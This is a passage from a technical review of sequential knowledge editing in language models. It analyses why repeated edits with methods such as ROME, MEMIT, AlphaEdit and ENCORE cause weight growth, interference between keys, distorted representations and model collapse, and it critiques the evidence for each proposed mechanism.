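which is an exponential limit. For an editor that protects earlier edits, the multiplier at edit t becomes 1 + g/t, where g = cC_k/α. Multiplying these together gives growth of roughly t^g, a power of the number of edits instead of a logarithm. With g = 1/4, the norm could rise about tenfold over 10,000 edits. Protecting earlier edits would thus weaken the feedback a great deal without removing it.

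The constant limit still holds after the change because the method that matches the batch solution computes every key and residual with the original weights. Growth in the edited matrix therefore can't make them longer.

Liu and colleagues accept that the limits on keys and residuals can scale with the weights, and they use this to explain the explosive growth they saw close to collapse. The linear limit is therefore a poor guide to long runs, because it describes editing while residuals stay roughly constant, which they seem to stop doing in long runs.

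Neither analysis fully describes the final stage. When MEMIT protected earlier edits, the norm jumped sharply at around 6,000 edits, which neither a logarithm nor a power of t would do. The earlier MEMIT run on GPT-J ended with a similar jump. Perhaps the search for a value vector starts to fail once the model is badly damaged, and returns vectors that are long even relative to the enlarged matrix.

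The two sides rest on different kinds of evidence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues checked their assumptions about value vectors against measurements, then extrapolated beyond the range they had observed. Liu and colleagues tracked the norm through 10,000 edits under all three kinds of update, but they compared only the order of the curves with their theory, and feedback would produce the same order. We also can't predict from an upper limit how close to it a real run will come.

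Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on the feedback loop, although they designed it for another purpose. They applied their batch-matching update to MEMIT's usual layer-by-layer procedure, computing every target value vector with the original model in one version and with the model as edited so far in the other. Using the edited model should reopen the loop, but after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3 8B, that version had a success rate of 93.8%, compared with 89.7% for the version that used the original model. On zsRE, the rates were 98.3% and 88.8%.

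The norms for this comparison aren't reported, but a model whose weights had grown out of control could hardly have answered so accurately. Weight explosion appears to require both targets that depend on the current weights and an update rule that applies each new edit at full strength, without accounting for what earlier edits changed.

### Growth without harm

A rising norm is less remarkable than it sounds, because adding almost any unrelated update to a large matrix makes it bigger. Gupta, Fang and colleagues called their finding very surprising, since an update Δ can in principle make a matrix W smaller: the new norm can lie anywhere between ‖W‖ − ‖Δ‖ and ‖W‖ + ‖Δ‖. But if W and Δ are treated as two long lists of numbers, the norm falls only when the cosine between them is below −‖Δ‖/(2‖W‖), so Δ has to point against W.

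Each matrix that MEMIT edits in GPT-J has about 67 million entries, and the cosine between two random lists of that length is typically about 1/8,000 in magnitude. To shrink the matrix, an update with 1% of its norm would need a cosine with it below −0.005, which is about 40 times the typical magnitude. Random updates of this size would therefore enlarge the matrix at practically every step. Only much smaller ones would have a real chance of shrinking it.

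The amount of growth is more informative than the fact that the norm grew. AlphaEdit doubled the norm in 100 batches, which 100 unrelated updates of equal size would do if each had about 17% of the original matrix's norm. MEMIT multiplied the norm by ten, which would require each such update to be as large as the original matrix. MEMIT's first batches are very unlikely to have been that large, so its updates must have grown over time, pointed in similar directions, or both.

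Ordinary training enlarges weights too. Gupta, Fang and colleagues examined versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained further, either on 20 billion tokens of Python code or on 110,000 programming questions and answers. The norms of the attention and MLP matrices rose in every case, including with LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. This growth didn't harm the models. Gupta, Fang and colleagues suggest this is because all the matrices grew together, whereas editing enlarges only a few. They didn't test this explanation. Another possible reason is that training on large amounts of text keeps correcting any errors the growth causes, while an edit optimizes for only a few facts.

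Moderate growth can be nearly harmless even when it affects only a few layers. The norm of layer 4 in Qwen3 8B rose by a quarter, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%.

A model can be damaged even if the norm of its edited weights stays stable. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* describes a simulation that repeatedly multiplies the edited matrix by random orthogonal matrices. These rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so the norm doesn't grow. But a large random rotation would point every output of the layer in an arbitrary direction, making the outputs useless to the layers above.

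## How enlarged layers drown out the rest of the model

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta and colleagues propose that as the edited layers' weights grow, their outputs become so large that they outweigh those of all the other layers. Their measurements support this for MEMIT after thousands of edits. It is harder to establish whether the size of the outputs causes the damage, because methods that limit the size also change how much each edit leaks to other facts.

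### One growing term in a sum

As described earlier, every attention block and MLP adds its output to a token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer it equals

h = h₀ + Σaᵢ + Σmᵢ

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer i. The model then rescales h to a standard length and converts it into probabilities for the next token, so the result depends mainly on the direction of h.

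Suppose one MLP's output has length 1, and everything else adds up to a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. If only that MLP's output grows, the sum turns toward it. When the model rescales the sum, here to length 1, the rest shrinks:

| Length of the growing output | Angle between it and the sum | Length of the rest after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84° | 0.995 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 100 | 6° | 0.10 |

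In the last row, the rest of the model has a tenth of its original strength. If it once gave one word odds of 150 to 1 over another, it now gives odds of less than 2 to 1, because the log odds shrink in proportion. Later blocks also rescale the stream before reading it, so they too receive a weakened version of the other layers' output.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the angle between the growing term and the sum approaches zero as the term grows. But this result only describes the limit, and in the table, the other terms keep most of their strength when the growing term increases tenfold. Whether the edited layers drown out the rest of the model therefore depends on how large their outputs become.

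### The edited layers' share of the output

Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. They ran the model on 30,000 Wikipedia examples before and after editing and measured the length of each block's output as a share of the total for all blocks. The model has 64 blocks, so the average share is about 1.6%. The MLP in layer 8 accounted for about 1% before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit, and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited MLPs together accounted for 85%.

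These shares don't account for direction, and outputs can partly cancel. If the outputs of the five edited blocks all pointed the same way, the other blocks together could turn the sum by only about 10 degrees. The other blocks would have more influence if the edited blocks' outputs canceled one another.

Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" because they think locate-and-edit methods succeed partly by giving the edited layers more influence. That may be true early in a series of edits, but after 10,000 MEMIT edits, when the edited layers dominated the sum, efficacy was about 50, the score of a model that has lost the edits.

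Layer 8's output also grew much faster than its weights. Before editing, the output's length was about 1% of the combined length for the blocks that MEMIT doesn't edit. Afterward, it was more than two and a half times that combined length (40 to 15). The ratio rose more than 200-fold, while the norms of the edited matrices rose about tenfold.

Shorter outputs from the unedited blocks may explain some of the difference, but overlapping keys probably explain much of it. The edits change the MLP's output for an ordinary token with key k by Δk, the sum of everything they leak to that key. An update built from subject keys acts along a limited number of directions. If ordinary keys share those directions, their outputs change far more than they would after a random update of the same norm, which spreads over thousands of directions. The enlarged outputs on Wikipedia text would then be accumulated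 leakage, and drowning out other layers would be one way that large leakage does harm.

### Displaced hidden states

Gupta, Fang and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL after 100, 500 and 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17. The residual stream kept its usual length up to that layer, but beyond it the stream became shorter as edits accumulated. After 2,000 edits, it had only about half its original length at layer 40. Growth in the edited layer's output doesn't fully explain this, because that growth alone should eventually have made the stream longer. Later layers must have added less, or added vectors that partly canceled the stream. The edited layer's share of the stream can still rise, because the total shrinks.

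They also trained linear classifiers to tell which of two layers a vector came from. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on the unedited model, but their accuracy fell for layers just after the edited one. After 2,000 edits, the classifiers misclassified vectors from some layers. Later layers therefore received inputs unlike those they had learned to process. However, a uniform shift in every vector could cause these errors without erasing any information.

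Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that hidden states move much earlier in a series of edits. They recorded the states at the edited layer for 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits. After 100 MEMIT edits, the average state had moved from its original position and the states had spread out. Both changes were much larger after 500 edits. The shift at 100 edits is more informative, because MEMIT's editing score on Llama 3 8B collapses after about 400 edits made one at a time, so the measurement at 500 may describe a model that had already failed.

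The norm and the damage also tend to rise together. When Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT with protection for earlier edits, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as the norm jumped. The growth could have caused the damage, or leakage could have caused both the growth and the damage. Experiments that limit the norm are a better test of whether growth is the cause.

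### Penalizing changes to the weights

Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation with a method called ENCORE, which changes MEMIT in two ways. The first is a penalty on the size of each update, λₙ‖Ŵ − W‖², which they add to MEMIT's objective. The solution becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and λₙ sets the strength of the penalty. The second change is early stopping. The search for a value vector normally continues after the model has started giving the new answer. ENCORE ends it at about the point where the new object becomes the most probable next token after every random opening.

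The table shows the results on Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Overall score | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 561 |
| MEMIT with the penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 71.9 | 367 |
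| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 524 |

Limiting the norm was not enough to repair all the damage. The penalty saved most of the edits, but the text remained as repetitive as before. Early stopping made the text varied again but saved far fewer edits.

With both changes, the layers' output shares were close to those of the unedited model, and average accuracy on six downstream tasks held up through all 10,000 edits. Llama 3 8B needed both changes for this, while Llama 2 7B did about as well on those tasks with the penalty alone.

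The benefit isn't universal. On GPT-2 XL, ENCORE scored 74.6 overall, only slightly above ordinary MEMIT's 74.2. On zsRE, the penalty reduced Llama 3 8B's efficacy from 96.5 to 90.4.

Even where the penalty helps, it may do so by reducing leakage. Adding λₙ to every eigenvalue of C₀ makes the most difference where the eigenvalues are small, so the update shrinks mainly along directions that ordinary keys seldom use. The earlier two-dimensional example, in which C has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and the edited key is (2, 1), shows the effect. With a residual of length 1 and both λ and λₙ set to 1, the formulas give:

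| | MEMIT | MEMIT with penalty | ROME | ROME with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Share of the edit stored | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical change to ordinary outputs | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With MEMIT, the penalty reduces both the norm and the typical leakage, though it raises the leakage to the key (2, −1) from zero to 0.13 of the residual. The penalty should therefore help MEMIT under either explanation, so we can't use its success to decide between them.

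ROME offers a sharper test because the penalty shrinks its update but increases its leakage to ordinary keys. This holds in general because, of all the updates that store an edit exactly, ROME's formula already gives the one that disturbs ordinary outputs least. The same applies to EMMET, ROME's batch version.

When Gupta and colleagues added the penalty to EMMET on Llama 2 7B, the overall score fell from 76.3 to 74.1 at best, and downstream performance got worse. A stronger penalty reduced the score to 72.6 and left downstream performance roughly the same as without one. They also found no comparable benefit for AlphaEdit, whose objective already penalizes large changes. The EMMET result favors leakage over size as the cause of damage, but the evidence is indirect because Gupta and colleagues don't report how much the penalty reduced EMMET's norm and don't explain why it failed.

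### Fixing the length of value vectors

Norm anchoring, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues used to break the feedback loop, limits the value vectors instead of the update. It rescales every new value vector to the typical length in the unedited model, which they estimate from 1,000 trial edits.

They inserted facts from CounterFact one at a time and recorded the first checkpoint where the overall score was 60 or below. RECT, one of the methods they tested, sets the smallest entries of each update to zero.

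| Method | Llama 3 8B, without → with anchoring | GPT-J, without → with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 → 1,500 edits | 1,600 → 3,200 edits |
| RECT | 400 → 1,400 edits | 2,800 → 4,800 edits |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 edits → no collapse | 17,000 edits → no collapse |

"No collapse" means the score stayed above 60 through all 20,877 facts. At the end of that run, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama 3 8B was 98% with anchoring and 66% without it. On Qwen2.5 7B, anchoring raised efficacy less, from 85% to 90%, and generalization fell slightly. Downstream scores on Llama 3 8B dropped to near zero within about 4,000 edits under the methods without anchoring. With anchored AlphaEdit, most remained stable to the end, although paraphrase detection declined noticeably.

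Anchoring doesn't seem to work by making each edit weaker. In a test of 1,000 separate edits to Llama 3 8B, it raised the overall score slightly, from 88.5 to 89.2 for MEMIT and from 88.0 to 89.4 for AlphaEdit. Even for the quarter of facts whose value vectors it shortened most, MEMIT's score fell only from 93.0 to 91.8. The exact length also matters little, since target lengths from 4.6 to 6.0 gave scores between 83.0 and 83.9 after 4,000 AlphaEdit edits.

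Anchoring also removed the early disadvantage of making the largest edits first, which the previous section described. After 300 MEMIT edits, the score was about 91 whether the largest or the smallest edits came first. But by 1,000 edits, the score with the largest edits first had fallen to 68.6, compared with 80.3 in the default order.

These results show that the length of value vectors affects how long a model keeps working under repeated edits, but they don't isolate the effect of weight growth. An edit leaks p times its residual to another key, so preventing residuals from lengthening also reduces leakage. Anchoring can also undo earlier damage, because if previous edits have enlarged the output for a key, the next edit at that key replaces it with one of normal length.

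Weight growth is probably not the only problem. The recursion predicts a limit on weight growth whenever value vectors have a fixed length, yet anchored MEMIT still collapses after 1,500 edits on Llama 3 8B. Anchored AlphaEdit lasts more than ten times as long, probably in large part because it also keeps its updates away from directions used by old facts and earlier edits.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that ENCORE's penalty doesn't stop the feedback loop because it limits each update rather than the value vector. They tested this on WikiBigEdit, a long stream of real changes to the database Wikidata, making one edit at a time. ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits. After 32,541 edits, its average score for edit success, generalization and locality was 3.8 without anchoring and 63.5 with it. Gupta and colleagues had tuned ENCORE for batches of 100 facts, so editing one fact at a time may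 have contributed to the collapse.

### Is size enough?

To test the effect of size directly, Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, compared MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with random low-rank changes of the same norm to the same layers. After 1,000 edits, accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.75% to 60.5%, and perplexity rose from 9.8 to 11.5. The random changes left MMLU accuracy at 62.5% and perplexity at 9.9.

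The contrast was greater for a subtler ability. Anand gave the model passages that conflicted with its memory of unedited facts, then measured whether its most confident choices between passage and memory were also its most accurate. The error measure rose by 0.102 after the MEMIT edits and by 0.005 after the matched random changes. Even random changes large enough to cut MMLU accuracy to 37% raised it by only 0.088.

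After 1,000 MEMIT edits, then, the direction of the changes matters much more than their size. But Qwen was still working at that point, so the experiment doesn't cover the extreme growth that accompanies collapse. The larger random changes show that size alone can do harm if the changes are large enough.

Restricting updates after an editor has computed them gives modest gains in sequential editing. Liu and colleagues applied four such methods, including RECT and one that removes certain directions from each update, to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. Each method kept the model usable for only a few hundred more edits, whereas protecting the keys of earlier edits kept models stable for thousands of edits.

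Weight growth may be partly a symptom of changes in particular directions. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a norm that rose from 105.5 to 20,947 during sequential editing of Llama 3. The norm grew less when editing protected the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, even though this protection did not target the norm. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* uses a formal equivalence between sequential editing and making all the edits at once to question whether sequential editing needs complex added constraints.

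Some of the most durable editors control both the size of updates and their overlap. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that standardize the gradients behind each update, using a running mean and spread from all edits so far. Early edits improved the success of later ones when this step was included, and the methods failed immediately without it. Ma and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how slowly the gradients drift, that the updates stay bounded in size and become nearly perpendicular to one another. Because these two properties occur together, the methods' success can't show which one prevents collapse.

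### Overfitting to the edited facts

The contribution of early stopping to ENCORE points to a separate fault, which is that edits make the model too ready to give the new answer. The overshoot described earlier in Llama 3 8B also appeared in the two other models that Gupta and colleagues tested, as these average probabilities show:

| Model | Facts from training | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EMMET | MEMIT with early stopping |
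|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

A high probability isn't harmful in itself, and the figures for ordinary facts may be low partly because a prompt can have several reasonable continuations. Still, early stopping helped all three methods on Llama 3 8B, while the penalty substantially helped only MEMIT. Early stopping raised the overall score after 10,000 edits from 61.9 to 72.8 for AlphaEdit and from 66.0 to 74.4 for EMMET. But it can stop too soon. In GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits much less probable than ordinary facts, and efficacy after 10,000 edits fell from 94.0 to 91.4.

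Early stopping probably also shortens the residual, since the search takes fewer steps away from the old value vector. Its benefit in long runs of edits could therefore come from smaller updates as much as from less overfitting. The two effects are easier to separate after a single edit, because the weights have not yet grown.

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT-J, for example changing the founder of Microsoft to Steve Jobs. They then asked it questions to which the new object (here, Steve Jobs) was not a sensible answer, such as which college Microsoft's founder attended. The average probability of the new object was 0.3% before editing, 41% after ROME and 26% after MEMIT.

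The effect was strongest for other questions about the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded. ROME raised the new object's probability on these questions from 0.6% to 54%. Before editing, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the new object on 80% of them, but afterward on only 7%. For questions about the founders of other companies, this figure fell only from 84% to 80%. This pattern fits the shared key, because all facts about Microsoft can receive the full residual, while most facts about other companies receive little of it.

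When Zhang and colleagues capped the norm of weight changes during fine-tuning, a tight cap prevented overfitting but also stopped edits from carrying over to reworded questions. When the cap was loose enough for edits to generalize, overfitting was severe.

Changing the target of the edit worked better. Zhang and colleagues gave an unedited model the new fact in its prompt, then searched for a value vector that would make the edited model process the question similarly. With ROME on GPT-J, this reduced the probability of the new object on other questions about the subject from 54% to 10%. Efficacy stayed at 100%, and success on paraphrases fell only from 99% to 96%. The update formula was the same, so the improvement came entirely from the value vector. The edited model still preferred the right answer on only 28% of the other questions about the subject, down from 80% before the edit.

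## Three other proposed mechanisms: fragile directions, broken geometry and captured attention

Key overlap and weight growth describe what an edit does to one matrix, while three other proposed mechanisms describe how that matrix's altered output affects later computation. The altered output may disturb directions that normally carry almost no signal, break up the arrangement in which the model stores related concepts, or dominate what later attention blocks pass on. All three mostly describe later stages of damage that begins with key overlap and long residuals, and the evidence for the first is weak.

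### Fragile directions

A layer's outputs vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that edits do their harm along the quiet directions, where even a small change is large compared with the normal signal. They recorded MLP outputs for 100,000 samples of web text and split the variation into perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value σₖ, which measures how much the outputs vary along it. With n samples, the typical variation along direction k is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the output by cₖ along that direction, the relative change is

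Rₖ = √n|cₖ| / σₖ

In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the largest singular value is 302.6 and the smallest is 7.55 × 10⁻⁶. A shift of 0.001 gives an Rₖ of about 0.001 along the strongest direction and about 42,000 along the weakest. Other layers have a similar range:

| Layer | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value | Effective rank, share of 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 79% |
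| 15 | 505 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 78% |
| 25 | 619 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 80% |
| 30 | 4,922 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 31 | 13,003 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 25% |

Ren and colleagues call this pattern dimensional collapse. But in five of the seven layers they list, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry a meaningful share of the variation, exceeds 75% of the total number of dimensions. Only the last two layers look collapsed, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit layers 4 to 8.

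A large Rₖ along a weak direction also follows from the definition, since dividing by a small number gives a large one. The shift can cause damage only if it affects what later layers compute, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a large Rₖ doesn't imply this. Later layers rescale the whole vector, but not each direction by its usual variation. A shift of 0.001 therefore stays tiny relative to the rest of the vector, and has little effect unless later weights are very sensitive to that direction.

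The extreme values come almost entirely from one direction per layer. After one AlphaEdit edit, Rₖ in layer 5 averaged 339 and reached a maximum of 1.38 million. The average covers 4,096 directions, so that maximum alone accounts for 337 of the 339. That direction may be a numerical artifact, because single-precision arithmetic, the usual format for such calculations, can't reliably measure a singular value tens of millions of times smaller than the largest.

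### Signs of a measurement problem

After a single edit, Rₖ was above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in most of the layers measured, with almost the same results for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME. These values don't necessarily show that the edit disturbed nearly every direction. In layer 15, the average without the one extreme direction was only about 1.1. Two unrelated texts would give nearly the same figure, because two independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average.

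Other results also suggest that the comparison mixed up texts in these layers:

- In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, the average change in layer 30 was 7.19 after an AlphaEdit edit to early layers. It was also 7.19 after an edit with MEND, which changes late layers.
- The same AlphaEdit edit changed layer 31 by only 0.08, although layer 31 receives the output of layer 30.
- In Llama 3.1, Ren and colleagues compared the 2,000 strongest directions in layer 30 before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.94 after two and 0.002 after four.

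The final layer of the DeepSeek model doesn't show these problems. There, one AlphaEdit edit raised Rₖ above 1 in a single direction, and Rₖ averaged around 0.01 over the others. This suggests that an ordinary edit disturbs most directions very little.

### Does Rₖ predict damage?

Ren and colleagues also compared Rₖ with editing performance as edits accumulated. The table gives Spearman correlations, where a negative value means performance was worse when Rₖ was higher. Reliability is the share of edits the model still reproduces, and portability is the share of related questions on which it uses the new fact correctly.

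| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 (not significant) | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 (not significant) | 0.64 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.35 (not significant) |

The p-values imply that each method was measured at about nine checkpoints. Any quantity that rises with the number of edits would correlate with damage in such a series. Across the eight edit counts for which Ren and colleagues report detailed scores, the number of edits alone correlates with reliability at −0.90 for MEMIT and −0.91 for ROME. Rₖ therefore adds little to what the number of edits already predicts. AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 83% to 69% over the full series, but Rₖ didn't correlate significantly with this decline.

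ROME's failure coincided with a change in the strongest directions. The match between the ten strongest directions before and after editing fell from 0.97 after 10 edits to 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability fell from 73% to 43% and then 2%. The directions may have changed because the model was already failing, but their change fits the collapse at least as well as the fragile-direction account does.

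Anand's comparison of MEMIT with random weight changes, described in the previous section, is also hard to explain on this account. Random changes of the same norm should affect the weak directions about as much as edits do, but they did almost no harm.

The fragile-direction account is largely compatible with key overlap. A ROME edit shifts another token's output by p times the residual, where p is the key overlap. The relative change along direction k is therefore |p| times the size of the residual's component along that direction, divided by σₖ/√n. Overlap and residual length determine the size of the shift, and the fragile-direction account adds only a claim about which directions it harms most.

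### A stricter test of damage

The benchmark in the same paper is more useful than the theory. Many earlier tests gave the model the preceding tokens of the correct answer and checked whether it predicted the next one. Ren and colleagues let the edited model write freely, then used Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to judge whether the answer had the right meaning. The judge agreed with human raters on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

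The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after sequential editing with the full zsRE set. SCR leaves the weights unchanged. It retrieves relevant new facts from a text store and adds them to the prompt.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
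| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit reduced locality by about two fifths, from 14.26 in the unedited model to 8.38. The starting score was low because the measure counts correct answers, and the unedited model couldn't answer most of these questions. AlphaEdit did much worse on a second dataset, which covers popular subjects. Locality there fell from 30.2 to 1.3.

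The edited models were also compared with the unedited model to see how often their answers matched token for token. With AlphaEdit, the answers matched for 20.7% of unrelated questions after one edit and 1.3% after the full sequence. Exact matching also counts harmless rewording as a change. Even with SCR, which doesn't alter the weights, only 46% of the answers matched after the full sequence.

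Ren and colleagues conclude that parameter-changing methods consistently damage core abilities, but their results for AlphaEdit are more mixed. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 53.1%, compared with 53.5% before editing, whereas ROME reduced it to zero. On Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, however, AlphaEdit scored near zero in sequential editing with every setting they tried.

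The benchmark measures how much damage occurs under realistic conditions, but we can't infer the cause from its scores. Interference between keys, growing weights and fragile directions could all lower them.

### Broken geometry

Language models often arrange related concepts in recognizable shapes. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the internal states for the months form a ring. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an edit distorts these shapes, and that the model then loses other knowledge that depends on them.

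They tested this in a small transformer trained on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. They arranged the entities in a circle in three different random orders. For each order, eight relations link each entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. One such fact might be that entity 567 is one step clockwise from entity 1154 in the first order. The training texts were random walks through these facts.

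The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circular order. It was about as accurate on held-out facts that it could infer by reversing a relation, and it answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations. Its internal states formed rings that followed the orders, so it had learned more than a list of separate facts.

Nishi and colleagues then inserted false facts and varied the distance around the circle between the old answer and the new one. They measured distortion by putting the distances between all pairs of entities' internal states into a matrix, D, and dividing the norm of the change in D by the norm of the original D. The table shows the average change in recall, in percentage points, for facts in an order that the edit neither targeted nor tried to protect.

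| Distance between old and new answer | ROME, change in recall | ROME, distortion | MEMIT, change in recall | MEMIT, distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −67.0 | 21.9 | −51.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −76.1 | 26.5 | −64.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | −77.9 | 28.7 | −70.3 | 7.7 |

Under AlphaEdit, recall fell by 0.9 points at distance 1 and by 66.1 at distance 4. When Nishi and colleagues used ROME to replace the model's mistakes with true facts, average recall still fell by about 22 points, and the edits that distorted the internal states most also reduced accuracy the most (r² = 0.905).

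The damage depends on distance, but most of the increase comes between distances 1 and 2. On an evenly spaced ring of 2,048 entities, neighbors are 0.18 degrees apart, so all four distances are tiny and distortion should increase gradually. The jump suggests a threshold that the ring's shape doesn't explain. From distance 3 to distance 4, MEMIT's distortion fell slightly while recall kept getting worse.

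The overlap formula accounts for much of the rest. If ROME edits entity i with residual r, the difference between the outputs for two other entities, j and l, changes by

(p(i,j) − p(i,l)) × r

The ring breaks because the entities overlap with the edited one by different amounts, so the edit moves some further than others. If the overlaps were equal, the entities would all move together and the ring would keep its shape. The ring breaks more when the residual is long. A more distant answer probably needs a longer residual, so distance may affect damage through residual length. Nishi and colleagues varied the distance but didn't separate its effect from that of residual length.

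Their small model also makes interference unusually severe. Its token vectors have 24 dimensions, so with the usual fourfold expansion in the MLP, each key has 96 entries. Random keys of that length typically overlap by 1/√96, or about 10%, compared with less than 1% in GPT-J. A single edit to a large model should therefore do much less damage than the table shows.

### Geometry in real language models

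Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers that were one, two or three months off. Larger errors distorted the ring of months more and lowered accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, although both changes were gradual. Larger errors also distorted the ring more in Mamba 2.8B, which isn't a transformer.

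Each prompt in the test begins with the month, so if the month is the edit's subject, three different facts share one key. This complicates the test because MEMIT handles such edits poorly, as the John Smith experiments showed. The months are also closely related, so the result doesn't show how far an edit to one month would disturb unrelated concepts.

Nishi and colleagues got a weaker result when they used ROME to move each of 25 European cities to another country in GPT-2 XL. Choosing the country farthest away in the model's internal space caused only 15% more distortion on average than choosing the nearest. After two edits to Paris, the internal states for all the cities and countries collapsed inward. The prompt was "Paris is a city in the country of", which has the form that triggers disabling edits in GPT-2 XL. The key mismatch may therefore have caused the collapse, unless the experiment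 used a corrected version of ROME.

Broken geometry is best understood as a later stage of interference. Nishi and colleagues connect it to superposition and to local weight updates that affect facts stored in the same region. Their account also offers an explanation for lost reasoning. If a model infers new facts from the arrangement of stored ones, an edit that disturbs the arrangement can also spoil answers the model never memorized. After ROME edits at distance 2, accuracy fell by 75 points on questions that combined two relations and by 67 points on direct recall.

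### Captured attention

In a prompt like "Marie Curie discovered", ROME changes the MLP output at the last token of "Marie Curie", but the model produces its answer at "discovered". Later attention blocks have to carry the new information from the first position to the second. *One Mask to Rule Them All* proposes that edits succeed by making this transfer overwhelm everything else, so the old fact remains in the model but no longer affects the answer.

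The main evidence is a breakdown of how much each block raises the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution rose 35-fold after a ROME edit, from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention blocks' contributions rose soon afterward. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edited layer changed less, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced a similar pattern in both models. The MLPs after the edited layers contributed about as much for old facts as for new ones.

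These measurements don't establish that attention blocks gave more weight to the subject. An attention block's contribution depends on both how much weight it gives a token and what it copies from that token, so a stronger vector at the subject could raise the contribution even if the attention weights stayed the same.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined the weights more directly and linked locality failures to attention drift, in which an edited model gives the edited subject too much attention. In an experiment with ROME, it disabled changes to the attention weights as a shortcut. For easy-to-edit facts, edit success stayed at 100%, locality rose from 16.0 to 40.3, and success on paraphrases fell from 100% to 91%. For hard facts, edits succeeded much less often.

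Excess attention therefore seems to cause some spillover, but not every edit relies on excess attention. The paper measured difficulty by how well edits worked without the shortcut, so the perfect score for easy facts is partly a result of how it sorted them. Still, some facts can be edited without the shortcut, which contradicts the stronger claim that edits generally work by capturing attention.

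### One mask for many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tested whether different edits depend on the same weights. It trained a single mask, a grid of zeros and ones that sets selected entries of the edited matrix to zero, on 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. Training favored a mask that restored the old answers, removed few weights and kept the model's other outputs close to normal. The paper then tested whether the same mask reversed 1,700 new edits. For MEMIT, the training and test sets each contained 1,000 facts inserted in one batch.

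An edit counts as reversed if the old object becomes more probable than the new one. The last column shows how often the model's top answer matched the unedited model's.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
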